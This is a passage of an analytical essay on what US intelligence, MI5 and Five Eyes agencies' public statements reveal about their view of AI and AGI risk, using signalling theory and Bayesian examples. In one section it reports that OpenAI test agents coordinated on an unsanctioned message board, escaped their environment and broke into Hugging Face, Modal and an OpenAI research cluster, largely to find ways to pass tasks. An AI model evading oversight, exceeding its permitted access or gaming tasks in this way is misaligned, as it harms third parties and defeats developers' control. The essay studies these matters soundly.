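# How national security agencies have engaged with advanced AI and AGI, and what this shows about their view of the risk

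## Inferring what security agencies think about AI

National security bodies are the intelligence and security services, armed forces, defence ministries and central coordinating offices that watch for threats to a state and respond to them. In 2025 and 2026, several of these bodies issued warnings about advanced artificial intelligence (AI), held exercises on it, hired people to work on it or had dealings with the companies that build it. Very few have published what they think of it. Outsiders therefore have to infer from an intelligence service's public actions how seriously it takes the prospect of machines as capable as people.

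Secrecy is the main obstacle to inferring what security agencies think about AI. An intelligence assessment can reveal how the agency obtained its information, which foreign programmes it watches and what it has failed to find out, so governments classify most of this work. What they publish is often a short version of a longer secret text, as with the US intelligence community's 2026 threat assessment. Readers cannot tell whether a topic missing from the public version is also missing from the secret one. The published text also needs careful reading, because officials chose to release it with some audience in mind, perhaps a legislature that sets their budget or a rival government they hope to deter.

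People who work at an agency are another source of evidence, but an official who speaks at a conference may hold a view that superiors reject. Careful writers say when they are speaking only for themselves. In August 2026, one of the outside investigators of a break-in by AI agents, who was not a security official, called it "a major warning shot" on the blog Planned Obsolescence, and added that this was a personal opinion and not that of the writer's employer or fellow investigators. It is harder to tell how far an employee's view differs from the institution's in a secret service, because the service cannot easily correct the employee without disclosing its own position.

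### Terms and risks

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI roughly as capable as humans across most or all cognitive tasks. Writers define the threshold differently, so two officials who both expect AGI by a given year may expect machines with quite different abilities. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that far exceeds human performance on most or all cognitive tasks. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, so which models qualify changes as the technology improves. Since an executive order of 29 September 2026, the US government's official term for AI in general has been "Super Intelligence", so the term in its documents covers far more than ASI.

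Officials who call AI dangerous usually mean one of three things. The first is misuse, in which people use AI to do harm, for example through cyberattacks or weapons development. The second is rivalry between states, in which another country gains a military, economic or intelligence advantage from AI. The third is loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot reliably stop or correct them.

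The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review of the scientific evidence, classes loss of control as a malfunction, separate from misuse. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* summarises the conditions under which loss of control might happen, including systems developing the ability to evade oversight and execute long-term plans. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, called loss of control "hypothesized" in its summary of the report and noted that regaining control could be expensive or even impossible.

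Officials who fear that a rival will get ahead have a reason to build AI faster, whereas officials who fear losing control of AI have a reason to slow down or to seek an agreement with that rival. An interviewee in a *Q&A* from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, said that national security usually concerns threats from one state to another, but that AI beyond human oversight could undermine human agency whichever country had developed it. Heavy spending on AI therefore does not by itself show whether an agency is worried about China, terrorists or the AI itself.

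Loss of control also has the least settled meaning of these terms. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, reviewed existing definitions and found that some implicitly include failures already occurring in current systems, while others apply only to highly advanced or even superintelligent AI. Some depend on whether people still direct and oversee the system reliably, others on whether they have any clear path to regaining control. Apollo instead proposed a scale from "deviation" through "bounded" to "strict" loss of control. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* uses a severity scale with a similar range. At level 5, corrective measures no longer work and few options for containment remain. An official who warns of "loss of control" without saying more could mean any point on such a scale.

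According to the same publication, people in AI policy often regard the risk as speculative and close to science fiction. This affects how official documents should be read, because officials lose a little standing when they raise a topic that invites ridicule, and those who avoid it may simply be prudent.

### Attention, assessment and action

A public act can show that an agency is looking at a risk (attention), that it has judged how serious the risk is (assessment), or that it has acted on that judgement (action). Attending a workshop shows only attention. So does writing a scenario, a description of a possible future that planners use to test their plans, because it doesn't include an estimate of how likely that future is. Assessment requires a judgement, such as a statement that an event is likely within five years, preferably with a level of confidence. Action means committing money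 or staff, or changing the rules.

Commentators often infer an agency's assessment of a risk from its attention or its actions. But an agency can study loss of control closely and conclude that it is very unlikely. An agency can also act without assessing the risk itself. If a legislature orders a defence ministry to set up an AI office, the order is evidence of what legislators believe, and the ministry may comply even though its officials think the office is a waste of time. Interpreting an action therefore requires knowing who decided on it and whether they could have declined.

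### Signals and their costs

Political scientists have long studied the closely related problem of how a government can tell whether another government means what it says. Robert Jervis gave an early answer in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), where he distinguished signals from indices. Snyder, in *Robert Jervis*, a survey of his colleague's work, explains that signals are indications of intent that are easy to give. An index is evidence of how an actor will behave that is too hard to fake, or too integral to what the actor is. A speech that promises vigilance about AI is a signal. The skills of an agency's staff are closer to an index, because they limit what the agency can do regardless of what its director announces. Jervis did not think indices were foolproof, and he examined how actors manipulate them once they know that others are watching.

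Later writers mostly speak of "cheap talk" and "costly signals", and use "signal" for any public act or document from which outsiders infer what an institution believes or intends. To send a costly signal, an institution must commit money or staff, or limit its own freedom of action, so it is unlikely to send one it does not mean.

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways leaders can make a signal costly, which are sinking costs and tying their hands. Leaders sink costs by spending money up front, as when a government mobilises troops. The money is gone whether or not a war follows, and a government that was bluffing would have preferred to keep it. Leaders tie their hands by arranging a penalty they face only if they fail to follow through. Fearon's main example is the audience cost, the punishment a leader suffers from voters and other domestic audiences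 after backing down from a public commitment.

Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noticed that Fearon's two categories differ both in when the sender incurs the cost and in whether the cost depends on what the sender does next. Combining these distinctions gives four types of signal, and Quek named the two that Fearon had not covered instalment costs and reducible costs. The examples in the table are invented to show how each type would look in a security agency.

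| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Does later conduct change the cost? | Invented example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | At the time of the signal | No | An agency pays for a large study of loss of control |
| Reducible | At the time of the signal | Yes, the sender recovers it by following through | An agency buys computers for testing AI models, which repay their price only if the tests go ahead |
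| Instalment | Later | No | An agency creates permanent posts for AI specialists |
| Tied hands | Later | Yes, the sender pays only by failing to follow through | A minister promises parliament a published assessment by a fixed date |

Real acts seldom fit one category. Quek's main example is an American nuclear base abroad, where construction is a sunk cost and upkeep, which he estimates at about $260 million a year for one NATO base, is an instalment cost. Slantchev similarly argues that military moves in general both sink costs and tie hands. Quek also separates announcement from execution, since a government that says it will build a base has sunk nothing yet. If it can still cancel, observers have to discount the promised instalments, and it may need to tie its hands in some other way to be believed. New AI offices and programmes raise the same problem, because a press release can precede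 the budget by a year and a later government can let the budget lapse.

Quek tested all four mechanisms in controlled experiments. With sunk, instalment and tied-hands costs, a low-cost signal was no more credible than a free one, and credibility rose sharply only when the cost was high. With reducible costs, credibility rose with each increase in cost. If the first pattern carries over to government agencies, a two-day workshop or a single job advertisement should be little more credible than a speech.

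Experienced politicians respond to costly signals. In *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon ran a survey experiment on members of the Israeli Knesset and found that both of Fearon's mechanisms affected how resolute they judged a state to be. The members still varied in how credible they found the signals. Yarhi-Milo argues elsewhere that perceptual biases and the interests and habits of organisations influence which indicators an observer treats as credible, and she predicts that political leaders and intelligence services will differ on this. Outsiders who study agencies are presumably no less prone to such biases, so a campaigner who already fears AI will find a scenario exercise more telling than a sceptic does.

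Fearon's theory needs some adjustment before it fits a secret service. His leaders want a rival to believe them, whereas an agency that hires AI specialists may not care what outsiders conclude. A cost that nobody incurred for show is harder to dismiss as a bluff. But audience costs require an audience that will notice a broken promise, and the only people able to notice may be a few legislators in a closed session. A high cost also shows that an institution takes something seriously but not what that is, so the specific danger has to be inferred from other evidence, such as the wording of a mandate or the task in a contract.

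### How far one signal should move an observer

Some arithmetic makes the difference between cheap and costly evidence concrete. All the figures in it are inventions. Suppose an observer starts with a 20% chance that an agency treats loss of control as serious. Expressed as odds, that is 20 to 80, or 0.25. Under Bayes' rule the observer updates by multiplication:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

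The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the agency treats the risk as serious, divided by the probability of seeing it if the agency does not. A probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds.

Now the agency publishes a scenario report, like those from exercises such as the Canadian workshop on AGI. Suppose 40% of agencies that take the risk seriously would publish one, and 20% of agencies that do not, since planners write scenarios about many subjects. The likelihood ratio is 2, so the odds that the agency takes the risk seriously rise to 0.25 × 2 = 0.5, and the probability rises to 0.5 ÷ 1.5, or 33%.

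Now suppose there is no scenario report, but an agency has moved experienced staff from other work into a permanent unit on loss of control. Perhaps 25% of serious agencies would do this, against 5% of the rest. The ratio is 5, so the odds become 0.25 × 5 = 1.25, and the probability is 1.25 ÷ 2.25, or 56%. The move is informative even though most serious agencies in this example never make it, because the others make it so rarely.

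An observer who sees both pieces of evidence might multiply again, which gives odds of 2.5, or a probability of 71%. This is valid only if the two are independent given the agency's view. They may not be, because one enthusiastic deputy director could have commissioned the report and then lobbied for the unit.

Copied reports are the extreme case. Suppose three documents describe the agency as worried, and each would have a likelihood ratio of 2 on its own. Multiplying the ratios gives 8, which raises prior odds of 1 to 4 to 2 to 1, a probability of 67%. But if the second and third documents merely repeat the first, they are as likely to appear whether or not the agency is worried. Each then has a ratio of 1, and the probability stays at 33%, where the first document left it. A newspaper, a think-tank paper and a dozen blog posts can therefore all repeat a claim about an intelligence service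 without adding any support for it.

The same calculation applies to silence, which reveals little about the views of agencies that work in secret. If 80% of agencies that take the risk seriously would say nothing in public, and 90% of the others would too, the likelihood ratio is 0.89 and the observer's estimate falls only from 20% to about 18%.

### The agent incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents being tested by OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were attempting ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks in which a model must exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden answer, and they ran with weaker safeguards than OpenAI's public products. They used an internal service that fetched software packages to reach the internet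 and to exchange messages, as agents in training runs had done in May and June. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reported for the research groups METR and Redwood Research that about 1,200 agents in separate test environments used an unsanctioned message board between 7 and 13 July. On 9 July one agent took control of part of an application on Modal, a cloud platform, and from 11 July agents ran code on Hugging Face's servers, largely to look for ways to pass tasks that no OpenAI model had solved. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. Meanwhile, agents turned back to OpenAI's own network and gained administrator access to a research cluster. OpenAI began investigating after a security alert on 19 July, traced the Hugging Face attack to its agents on 20 July, and said so publicly the next day.

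Whether this was loss of control depends on the definition. No human directed the break-in, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company missed and failed to act on several earlier signs. But OpenAI began to stop the runs once it noticed them, and it quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible, so the case does not count if loss of control means that people cannot regain it. The evidence is also narrower than the amount of coverage suggests. The Axios article draws on OpenAI's own technical report. METR and Redwood did their own analysis of the agents' behaviour, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July.

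An official's warning that AI agents might escape their developers' control is weaker evidence of an agency's view if it was made after 21 July 2026. Before that date many colleagues thought the idea speculative, but afterwards anyone who followed the news could have given the same warning. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an early warning would come from 30% of agencies that take the risk seriously and 6% of the rest. That ratio of 5 would raise an observer's estimate that the agency takes the risk seriously from 20% to 56%. If the figures after the breach are 60% and 40%, the ratio drops to 1.5 and an identical warning raises the estimate only to 27%.

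## The US intelligence community's 2026 threat assessment

In the Annual Threat Assessment, the US intelligence agencies jointly describe the threats they see to the country. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the agencies, released the 2026 edition on 18 March. Tulsi Gabbard, then the director, presented it to the Senate intelligence committee that day and to the House intelligence committee the next. Because all the agencies contributed, the assessment is harder to dismiss as one official's opinion than a speech or an interview.

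The U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) wrote the report in response to a provision of the Intelligence Authorization Act for fiscal year 2021. ODNI's National Intelligence Council prepared it with every agency and the wider US government, using information available up to 14 March. It focuses on the most direct and serious threats of the next year, and the intelligence community offers policymakers more information in a classified setting.

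The agencies have to report every year, so a new edition is not in itself evidence of their view of AI. The choice of topics and the wording can be some evidence, but including a paragraph on AI takes the agencies little effort and commits nobody to spend money. In the commentary *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment*, Kozlowskyj (2026) pointed out that the administration was cutting federal research on technology while the agencies were describing leadership in AI and chips as central to American security. The agencies do not set that budget, but the mismatch suggests that their assessment did not bind the people who do.

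Gabbard (2026), in *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*, told senators that the assessment follows the order of priorities in the president's National Security Strategy, with threats to the homeland first. The foreword also credits President Trump with sealing the border with Mexico. A topic's position in the document therefore partly reflects what the White House cares about.

### What the agencies wrote about AI

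AI takes up about one of the assessment's 34 pages. It shares a section, "Technological Challenges", with quantum computing. That section comes after the threats to the homeland and before the sections on military, space and cyber threats and weapons of mass destruction. Elsewhere the agencies mention AI only in passing. They expect AI and quantum computing to have a significant effect on national security, note that AI combined with commercial imagery will help many militaries find targets in real time, and describe China's efforts to depend less on the United States for semiconductors and AI. The sections on cyber threats and weapons of mass destruction do not mention AI.

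Most of the page on AI is about rivalry between states. The U.S. Intelligence Community argues that global leadership in AI gives the United States a first-mover advantage, and that progress by other powers challenges American economic competitiveness and security. It calls China the most capable competitor and says China aims to displace the United States as the global leader by 2030. It lists China's strengths as a large talent pool, extensive data, government funding and growing foreign partnerships. According to the assessment, both countries want to make advanced chips at home because only a few regions can design and manufacture them, and the largest AI models cannot be trained at their present speed and scale without them.

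The agencies also describe military and intelligence uses of AI. Combatants in recent conflicts have already used it to influence targeting and speed up decisions, which the agencies regard as a significant shift in modern warfare. AI could also help to design weapons, affect both attack and defence in cyberspace, and make uncrewed vehicles more autonomous, and it lets intelligence analysts make sense of very large data sets. Several of these uses are opportunities for the United States as much as threats to it. The page does not mention misuse by terrorists or criminals, which many AI researchers worry about.

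The wording on AI is less firm than in much of the rest of the report. Elsewhere, the intelligence community (IC) marks its judgements with words such as "probably" and "almost certainly", or with the phrase "the IC assesses". For instance, it assesses that Chinese leaders do not currently plan to invade Taiwan in 2027, and it projects that the missiles threatening the US homeland will increase from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035. On the AI page, which has none of these markers, the IC either states something flatly, such as that AI's impact will grow, or mentions a possibility without estimating its probability. The only date on the page is 2030, which is China's target, and the IC does not judge whether China will meet it.

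### Human control and "AI autonomy"

Two sentences on the page concern control of AI itself. The agencies call it essential that "humans maintain control of the machines and how AI is used", after noting worldwide interest in generative AI, which produces text, images, video and audio. They also write that the military and intelligence applications they list carry risks that require "careful human engineering to appropriately mitigate risk of AI autonomy" before broad deployment.

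Both sentences are recommendations. Neither includes an estimate of how likely people are to lose control of AI, how soon it could happen or how much harm would follow, and neither names a system or an incident. They are good evidence that the intelligence community is paying attention to the risk, but weak evidence of how serious it thinks the risk is. It presumably thinks the risk is real, since it recommends guarding against it, but an official could endorse both sentences while believing that the danger is small and easily managed.

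The agencies also don't make clear which danger they mean. Keeping control of "the machines" guards against loss of control, but keeping control of "how AI is used" might guard against misuse by people. The second sentence refers back to targeting, weapons design, cyber operations, uncrewed vehicles and intelligence analysis, so "AI autonomy" might mean little more than a drone attacking the wrong vehicle. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) treats it as a special warning about autonomy in warfare. That reading fits most of the list, though software that sifts data for analysts is not a weapon. A drone error would presumably rank near the bottom of Apollo Research's scale of loss of control, and the agencies give no sign that they were considering the most severe outcomes on that scale.

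The agencies finished the report four months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so the two sentences are a little more informative than they would be if written now.

### Gabbard's testimony

The director used stronger language than her agencies had. In her prepared remarks, published in ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), she calls it critical that humans remain in control both of how AI is used and of machines that "may threaten to autonomously violate the interests of the American people". Transcripts show that she repeated the phrase to both committees, on separate days. The agencies had treated autonomy as a property of applications, for engineers to manage, but she described the machines themselves as a possible threat, with no hostile state or criminal behind them.

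Gabbard (2026), in *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to HPSCI*, gave the House committee much the same account of AI as the Senate had heard, with some differences on China. The table compares the four texts.

| Text | China's aim to lead by 2030 | Human control | Adoption of AI at scale | AI and cyber threats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Intelligence Community, written assessment | Included | "Essential" | Something China is driving | AI could influence attack and defence |
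| ODNI, prepared remarks | Included | "Critical" | "Poses risks" | AI will "likely" accelerate the threats |
| Gabbard, Senate, 18 March | Omitted | "Critical" | "Poses serious risks" | AI will "likely" accelerate the threats |
| Gabbard, House, 19 March | Included | "Critical" | "Poses serious risks" | AI will "likely" accelerate the threats |

The column on adoption shows the clearest change of emphasis. The written assessment describes widespread adoption of AI as an advantage that China is pursuing, while the testimony describes it as a danger in itself, whichever country adopts it. The prepared remarks introduce this point with the clause "Even if China does completely overtake the U.S.", which would make more sense if it read "does not". Gabbard left the clause out on both days.

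Gabbard told both committees that she was presenting the agencies' assessments and not her personal views, and she repeated this throughout her Senate testimony. The phrase "the IC assesses" occurs three times in the prepared remarks and about thirty times in the Gabbard transcript. She applied it there to the claims that AI capabilities are advancing rapidly and that China is the most capable competitor, but not to the sentence about human control. One explanation is that the agencies have no formal judgement on the matter. A more mundane one is that the sentence was advice, while analysts assess facts and forecasts.

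Her most definite forecast about AI was that innovation in it would probably accelerate cyber threats, because attackers and defenders would both use it to work faster and more effectively. She gave the example of an operation in August 2025, in which "cyber actors" used an AI tool to steal data from governments, health services, emergency services and religious institutions and extort them. She did not identify the actors. Defense One reported that China ran the operation, but neither the prepared remarks nor the transcripts support that.

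### Changes since 2024

The 2024 and 2025 editions also discussed AI, but with different concerns. According to Defense One, the agencies wrote in 2024 that AI was "moving into its industrial age". They described its economic promise and possible disruption, and said it could help develop chemical weapons or new materials for the Chinese and Russian militaries. They also expected governments to use generative AI and other intrusive technologies to repress opponents abroad, and warned that authoritarian governments could use AI for fake content and mass surveillance.

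The 2025 assessment mentioned Russian deepfakes, which are convincing fake recordings or images, but paid more attention to Russia's use of AI on the battlefield, particularly against drones. It also described a Chinese national strategy to become the most influential AI power by 2030. The 2026 passage on China continues this theme and gives the same date.

Kozlowskyj writes that the 2026 edition is the first with a dedicated section on technological challenges. That may be true of the heading, but AI was not a new subject. Defense One says more cautiously that the agencies treated AI far more prominently than in the previous two years. A new heading is also weak evidence that the agencies changed their view. Small Wars Journal (2026), comparing the same three editions, found a clear shift in how the agencies understand the whole global threat environment, so the treatment of AI changed along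 with much else.

In 2026, the agencies largely dropped the subject of AI in disinformation, which senior officials had warned about at the 2024 hearing on that year's assessment. Avril Haines, Gabbard's predecessor, said then that Russia was using AI tools in its influence operations in Ukraine. William Burns, then director of the CIA, described AI-generated videos meant to inspire attacks by individuals. Defense One found no meaningful mention of AI in disinformation or election interference in the 2026 report or at the Senate hearing. The agencies still list disinformation among Russia's tools, but they don't connect it to AI.

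### Is AI a top threat or a magnifier of other threats?

Reporters and commentators drew opposite conclusions about the agencies' view. Defense One reported in its headline that US intelligence had elevated AI to a top global threat. The Defense Post's *AI Tops National Security Threat List in 2026 US Intel Report* ranked AI first.

The assessment does not support that ranking. The agencies name their top concerns for the homeland as organised crime, drug trafficking, migration, Islamist ideology and terrorism, competition between major powers, and weapons of mass destruction. AI might fall under competition between major powers, but the agencies do not name it. The technology section comes early, but this is weak evidence of a ranking, because the agencies say only that they organised the later sections by type of threat and by region. The Defense One article is more careful than its headline,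 and calls AI a "major subtheme" that affects each of the threats from China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and terrorists.

The journalist Ken Klippenstein reached a similar view in *Is the AI Apocalypse for Real?* (Klippenstein, 2026), published on 14 September. He argued that almost everyone who talks about the danger of AI is selling something. Technology companies profit from the attention that alarming predictions bring, he wrote, and treating AI as a national security issue makes it seem too important for the public to interfere with. He recommended listening to the intelligence agencies instead. By his account, they share none of the hysteria and see AI as simply magnifying existing threats, a view he thinks is basically right.

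This argument is appealing partly because the agencies have a motive to exaggerate threats. Klippenstein concedes that they are "far from immune to threat inflation", and an agency that tends to inflate threats is more believable when it plays one down. But the agencies could also have a motive to understate AI's risks, because an administration that wants to lead the world in AI has a reason to stress competition with China and keep quiet about any danger that might justify slowing down.

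Most of the text fits Klippenstein's description. Targeting, weapons design and cyber operations all existed before modern AI, and the agencies expect AI to make them faster or more effective. Kozlowskyj similarly reads the report as treating AI and quantum computing as force multipliers for adversaries. She adds that the agencies present AI as a structural force that is changing competition among all states at once. This is a larger claim than Klippenstein's, but it is still about existing rivalries.

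The word "simply" is harder to defend. If AI only magnified existing threats, every danger would start with a hostile state, a terrorist or a criminal, and could be countered by stopping them. But Gabbard warned the Senate about machines that might autonomously act against American interests. Even the milder sentence on AI autonomy in the written assessment describes a risk from the applications themselves, including those the United States might deploy. Klippenstein could reply that these passages are brief, give no estimate of likelihood and look like standard cautions. That would be fair, but it supports a narrower conclusion than his, namely that the agencies gave far more space to rivalry than to loss of control and never publicly compared the two dangers.

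His article also appeared six months after the March assessment. The incidents of July 2026 happened in between and may have changed opinions inside the agencies.

### What silence about superintelligence can prove

The assessment never uses the terms "artificial general intelligence" or "superintelligence", and Gabbard did not use them in either hearing. The simplest explanation is that the report focuses on the next year. CSO Online's *ODNI to CISOs on threat assessments* (2026), an article for corporate security chiefs, described the 2026 edition as a move away from a "global, future-leaning assessment". Agencies that expect AGI in 2030 could leave it out of such a document without discounting it.

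However, the assessment looks further ahead on other subjects. Its missile projection runs to 2035, and the passage next to the one on AI discusses a quantum computer powerful enough to break current encryption, which it acknowledges no country has built. It calls the timeframe for the transition to quantum computing unclear but still devotes a paragraph to what such a computer would do to financial, medical and government secrets. It could have discussed AGI in the same way, as an uncertain technology with serious consequences, so the omission is more informative than it would be in a report confined to present dangers.

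The comparison between quantum computers and AGI has limits, because a machine that breaks codes is a familiar problem for an intelligence agency. The assessment can identify the information it would expose and a defence against it, new encryption that resists quantum computers. AGI has no agreed definition, and officials disagree about whether it is a danger, an American advantage or a fantasy. A council that must reconcile the views of many agencies might leave AGI out because the agencies could not agree on what to say about it.

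Omissions elsewhere in the report are another reason to be cautious about inferring the agencies' concerns from what it leaves out. Kozlowskyj notes that it never names Volt Typhoon or Salt Typhoon, which she calls China's most consequential cyber intrusions into American infrastructure, although it does describe Chinese hacking in general terms. The National Interest (2026), which otherwise praised the assessment, complained that it hedges on specific cyber operations now under way. These omissions are not plausible evidence that the agencies had stopped worrying about Chinese hackers.

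AI-generated disinformation is an even closer parallel. Intelligence leaders warned Congress about it in 2024, but the 2026 assessment barely mentioned it. Defense One found that AI-made falsehoods had spread across social media in the meantime, often with Chinese or Russian support, and connected the omission with the Trump administration's campaign against efforts to police misinformation. The day before the assessment came out, the European Union's foreign policy chief, Kaja Kallas, warned that AI had taken "cognitive warfare to the next level". If officials can leave out a threat for political reasons soon after describing it in public, they could also leave out one they have never publicly described.

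The omission of superintelligence should therefore only slightly lower an observer's estimate of the chance that the agencies consider it a serious danger. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 70% of agencies that hold this view would leave superintelligence out of a public assessment focused on the next year, and that 95% of other agencies would also leave it out. An observer who began with an estimate of 20% should then lower it to about 16%.

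## Public warnings from MI5, the Five Eyes agencies and China's security ministry

The American agencies wrote two sentences about human control of AI, in a report that Congress required. Five months earlier, Ken McCallum, director general of Britain's domestic security service MI5, had gone further in an annual speech whose subjects he could choose. In *MI5 Security Threat Update 2025*, McCallum (2025) told an invited audience on 16 October that MI5 had to think about "non-human, autonomous AI systems which may evade human oversight and control". The cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes countries issued a joint warning about AI in June 2026, and China's Ministry of State Security published several of its own. They all called AI dangerous but disagreed about whether it could be a threat without a human enemy.

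### McCallum's speech of October 2025

McCallum spent most of the speech on terrorism, Russia, Iran and China. He raised AI near the end, as "one last risk", and gave it about 290 of roughly 2,700 words. About half of those words concerned autonomous systems. In the rest, he described how terrorists try to use AI for propaganda, weapons research and reconnaissance, how states use it to manipulate elections and improve cyberattacks, and how MI5 uses it, for example to search a large set of images for the one with a gun in it.

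He supported the earlier parts of the speech with figures. MI5 and the police had disrupted 19 late-stage attack plots since the start of 2020, and MI5 had tracked more than 20 potentially lethal plots backed by Iran in a single year. He gave no case, number or date when he discussed autonomous AI, which is unsurprising because he placed that danger in the future. His audience learned that MI5 was considering the risk, but not how likely MI5 thought it was.

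He hedged the passage heavily. He called the risks "potential" and "future", and said the systems "may" evade control. He said he would choose his words carefully because of the risk of hype and scaremongering, that he was not forecasting Hollywood scenarios, and that he was on the whole a "tech optimist". His firmest statement was that it would be reckless to ignore AI's potential to cause harm, even though it may never "mean" us harm. It is unusual for a security service to separate harm from intent, since most of its work is finding out what hostile people intend.

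McCallum hedged, but he described the danger more clearly than the American agencies did the following March, when they wrote only of "AI autonomy". He spoke of AI evading oversight, which is close to what researchers mean by loss of control, but he did not say whether people could regain control afterwards.

He was vaguer about what MI5 was doing, and named no unit, budget or deadline. He said that people would expect MI5, the signals intelligence agency GCHQ and the AI Security Institute, a government body that studies advanced AI, to be "thinking deeply" about what defending the country might require in future. He finished with "We're on the case." Some newspapers overstated this. The Independent's *MI5 looking at potential risk from out-of-control AI* (2025) began by reporting that British spies had started work on tackling the risk from rogue AI, but McCallum had claimed only that they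 were thinking about it.

The speech is therefore good evidence of attention, though it took little effort to give. It did carry some risk of ridicule, which McCallum evidently expected, and Insurance Journal (2025) explained the speech with a reference to the "Terminator" films. A warning about terrorists using chatbots would have carried less of that risk. The speech is also stronger evidence because he gave it nine months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

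### MI5 a year later

An archived copy of MI5's *News and Speeches* lists no further public statements on AI between October 2025 and March 2026. McCallum returned to the subject in his next annual speech, on 13 October 2026, and said more about both misuse and the technology itself.

On misuse, he said that AI was already "supercharging" the contest between cyber attackers and defenders, and that MI5 had caught terrorists trying to use it to improve their reconnaissance and attack methods. According to LBC's *AI could give terrorists access to bioweapons if guardrails fail*, he gave the greatest weight to a misuse that had not happened yet, AI's potential to "change the stakes" on existing or new biological weapons. Answering questions afterwards, he described two risks. If the safeguards on AI models fail, AI could pass dangerous knowledge to terrorists who have long wanted such weapons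 but lacked the skill to make them. It could also generate new pathogens.

He then discussed risks from AI itself, which he called the "alignment problem". Researchers use this term for the difficulty of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He said that humanity had no experience of facing an actor smarter than itself, and that this deserved the serious attention it was getting, "including in MI5". He was describing something close to superintelligence, though he did not use the word. The American agencies had left superintelligence out of their assessment.

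To guard against the charge of hype, he had presented himself in 2025 as an optimist about technology. In 2026 he instead pointed to 30 years of judging whether threats were credible and said that neither he nor his organisation was easy to alarm, according to Rediff's *AI Poses Grave National Security Risks, Says MI5 Head* (2026). In the remarks that the press reported, he ranked biological weapons first among misuses of AI but did not compare them with the alignment problem, so it is unclear whether MI5 worries more about terrorists with AI or about AI that nobody controls.

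The most substantial announcement was an AI Threat Assessment Centre inside MI5. CNA's *AI could 'change the stakes' on bioweapons* reported that MI5 had already launched it that year. The centre draws on the AI Security Institute, the National Crime Agency and GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre. UA.News' *MI5 establishes AI threat assessment center in the UK*, relaying a Politico Europe article, describes it as MI5's third analytical centre, after those for terrorism and state threats. Its staff are to separate real threats from exaggeration and give government departments one shared assessment, while ministers decide how to respond.

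In Quek's terms, the centre is an instalment cost, because MI5 has to keep paying for analysts who could be working on Russia or Iran. Press reports gave neither its staff numbers nor its budget, so the size of that cost is unknown. How much of the centre's work concerns loss of control is also unclear. UA.News lists its subjects as terrorism, state threats and biological weapons, which all involve human enemies, but the AI Security Institute takes part, so the centre plausibly does some work on AI itself.

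The centre's task also suggests that the British government has not yet reached a settled view of AI. McCallum said he wanted to avoid the confusion that conflicting assessments from different departments would cause, and officials who already agreed would have little need for a new body to reconcile them. He may only have been anticipating disagreement. Either way, the centre is meant to help reach an assessment, so outsiders cannot tell from its creation how serious officials will judge the risk to be.

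McCallum also said that AI had begun to change how MI5 plans. El Balad's *جهاز الأمن الداخلي البريطاني*, also relaying Politico, reported his remark that specialist teams studying how Britain's adversaries might act over the next five years were seeing those timescales shrink. That remark, which concerned hostile states and terrorists, was the nearest he came to a forecast about AI. He considered it his responsibility to make the service change faster than people usually like.

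### The Five Eyes statement of June 2026

The Five Eyes cyber security agencies addressed their three-page statement of 22 June 2026, *The AI shift in cyber risk*, to the boards and executives of companies and other organisations. Six officials signed it.

| Country | Signatory | Agency |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | Stephanie Crowe | Australian Cyber Security Centre, part of the Australian Signals Directorate |
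| Canada | Rajiv Gupta | Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, part of the Communications Security Establishment |
| New Zealand | Catriona Robinson | National Cyber Security Centre, part of the Government Communications Security Bureau |
| United Kingdom | Richard Horne | National Cyber Security Centre, part of GCHQ |
| United States | Nick Andersen | Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency |
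| United States | David Imbordino | Cyber Security Directorate of the National Security Agency |

Most of these agencies belong to signals intelligence services, but their job is to help other organizations defend their networks. So the statement is better evidence of what network defenders think than of what intelligence analysts think.

The agencies wrote that they expected frontier models to exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they added. They did not say what would happen within months, and journalists interpreted the timeline differently. NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn* (2026) reported that AI models might soon breach and "overwhelm" the defences of governments and businesses, though the agencies never used the word "overwhelm". NTD also attributed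 the statement to the Five Eyes Intelligence Oversight and Review Council, which did not sign it. CyberScoop's *Intel agencies* interpreted the timeline as the months until models with advanced hacking abilities, such as Anthropic's Fable 5, became available to the public.

The agencies' own wording supports only a looser claim, that AI will change cyber security very quickly. They gave no probability or level of confidence. They also wrote that assumptions about cyber risk can become outdated in months, which is a reason to review plans often but doesn't predict any particular attack.

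Horne, one of the signatories, was more precise in a lecture. *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, an account of the lecture by the British think tank RUSI, reports his agency's assessment that by 2028 attackers will likely use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale across critical infrastructure. This gives a date, a target and a likelihood, so it counts as an assessment in a way that "months" does not. The two statements are compatible, because a model may be able to carry out an attack well before attackers use it widely.

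The advice is conventional. The agencies told leaders to:

- cut unnecessary access to their systems and connections to the outside;
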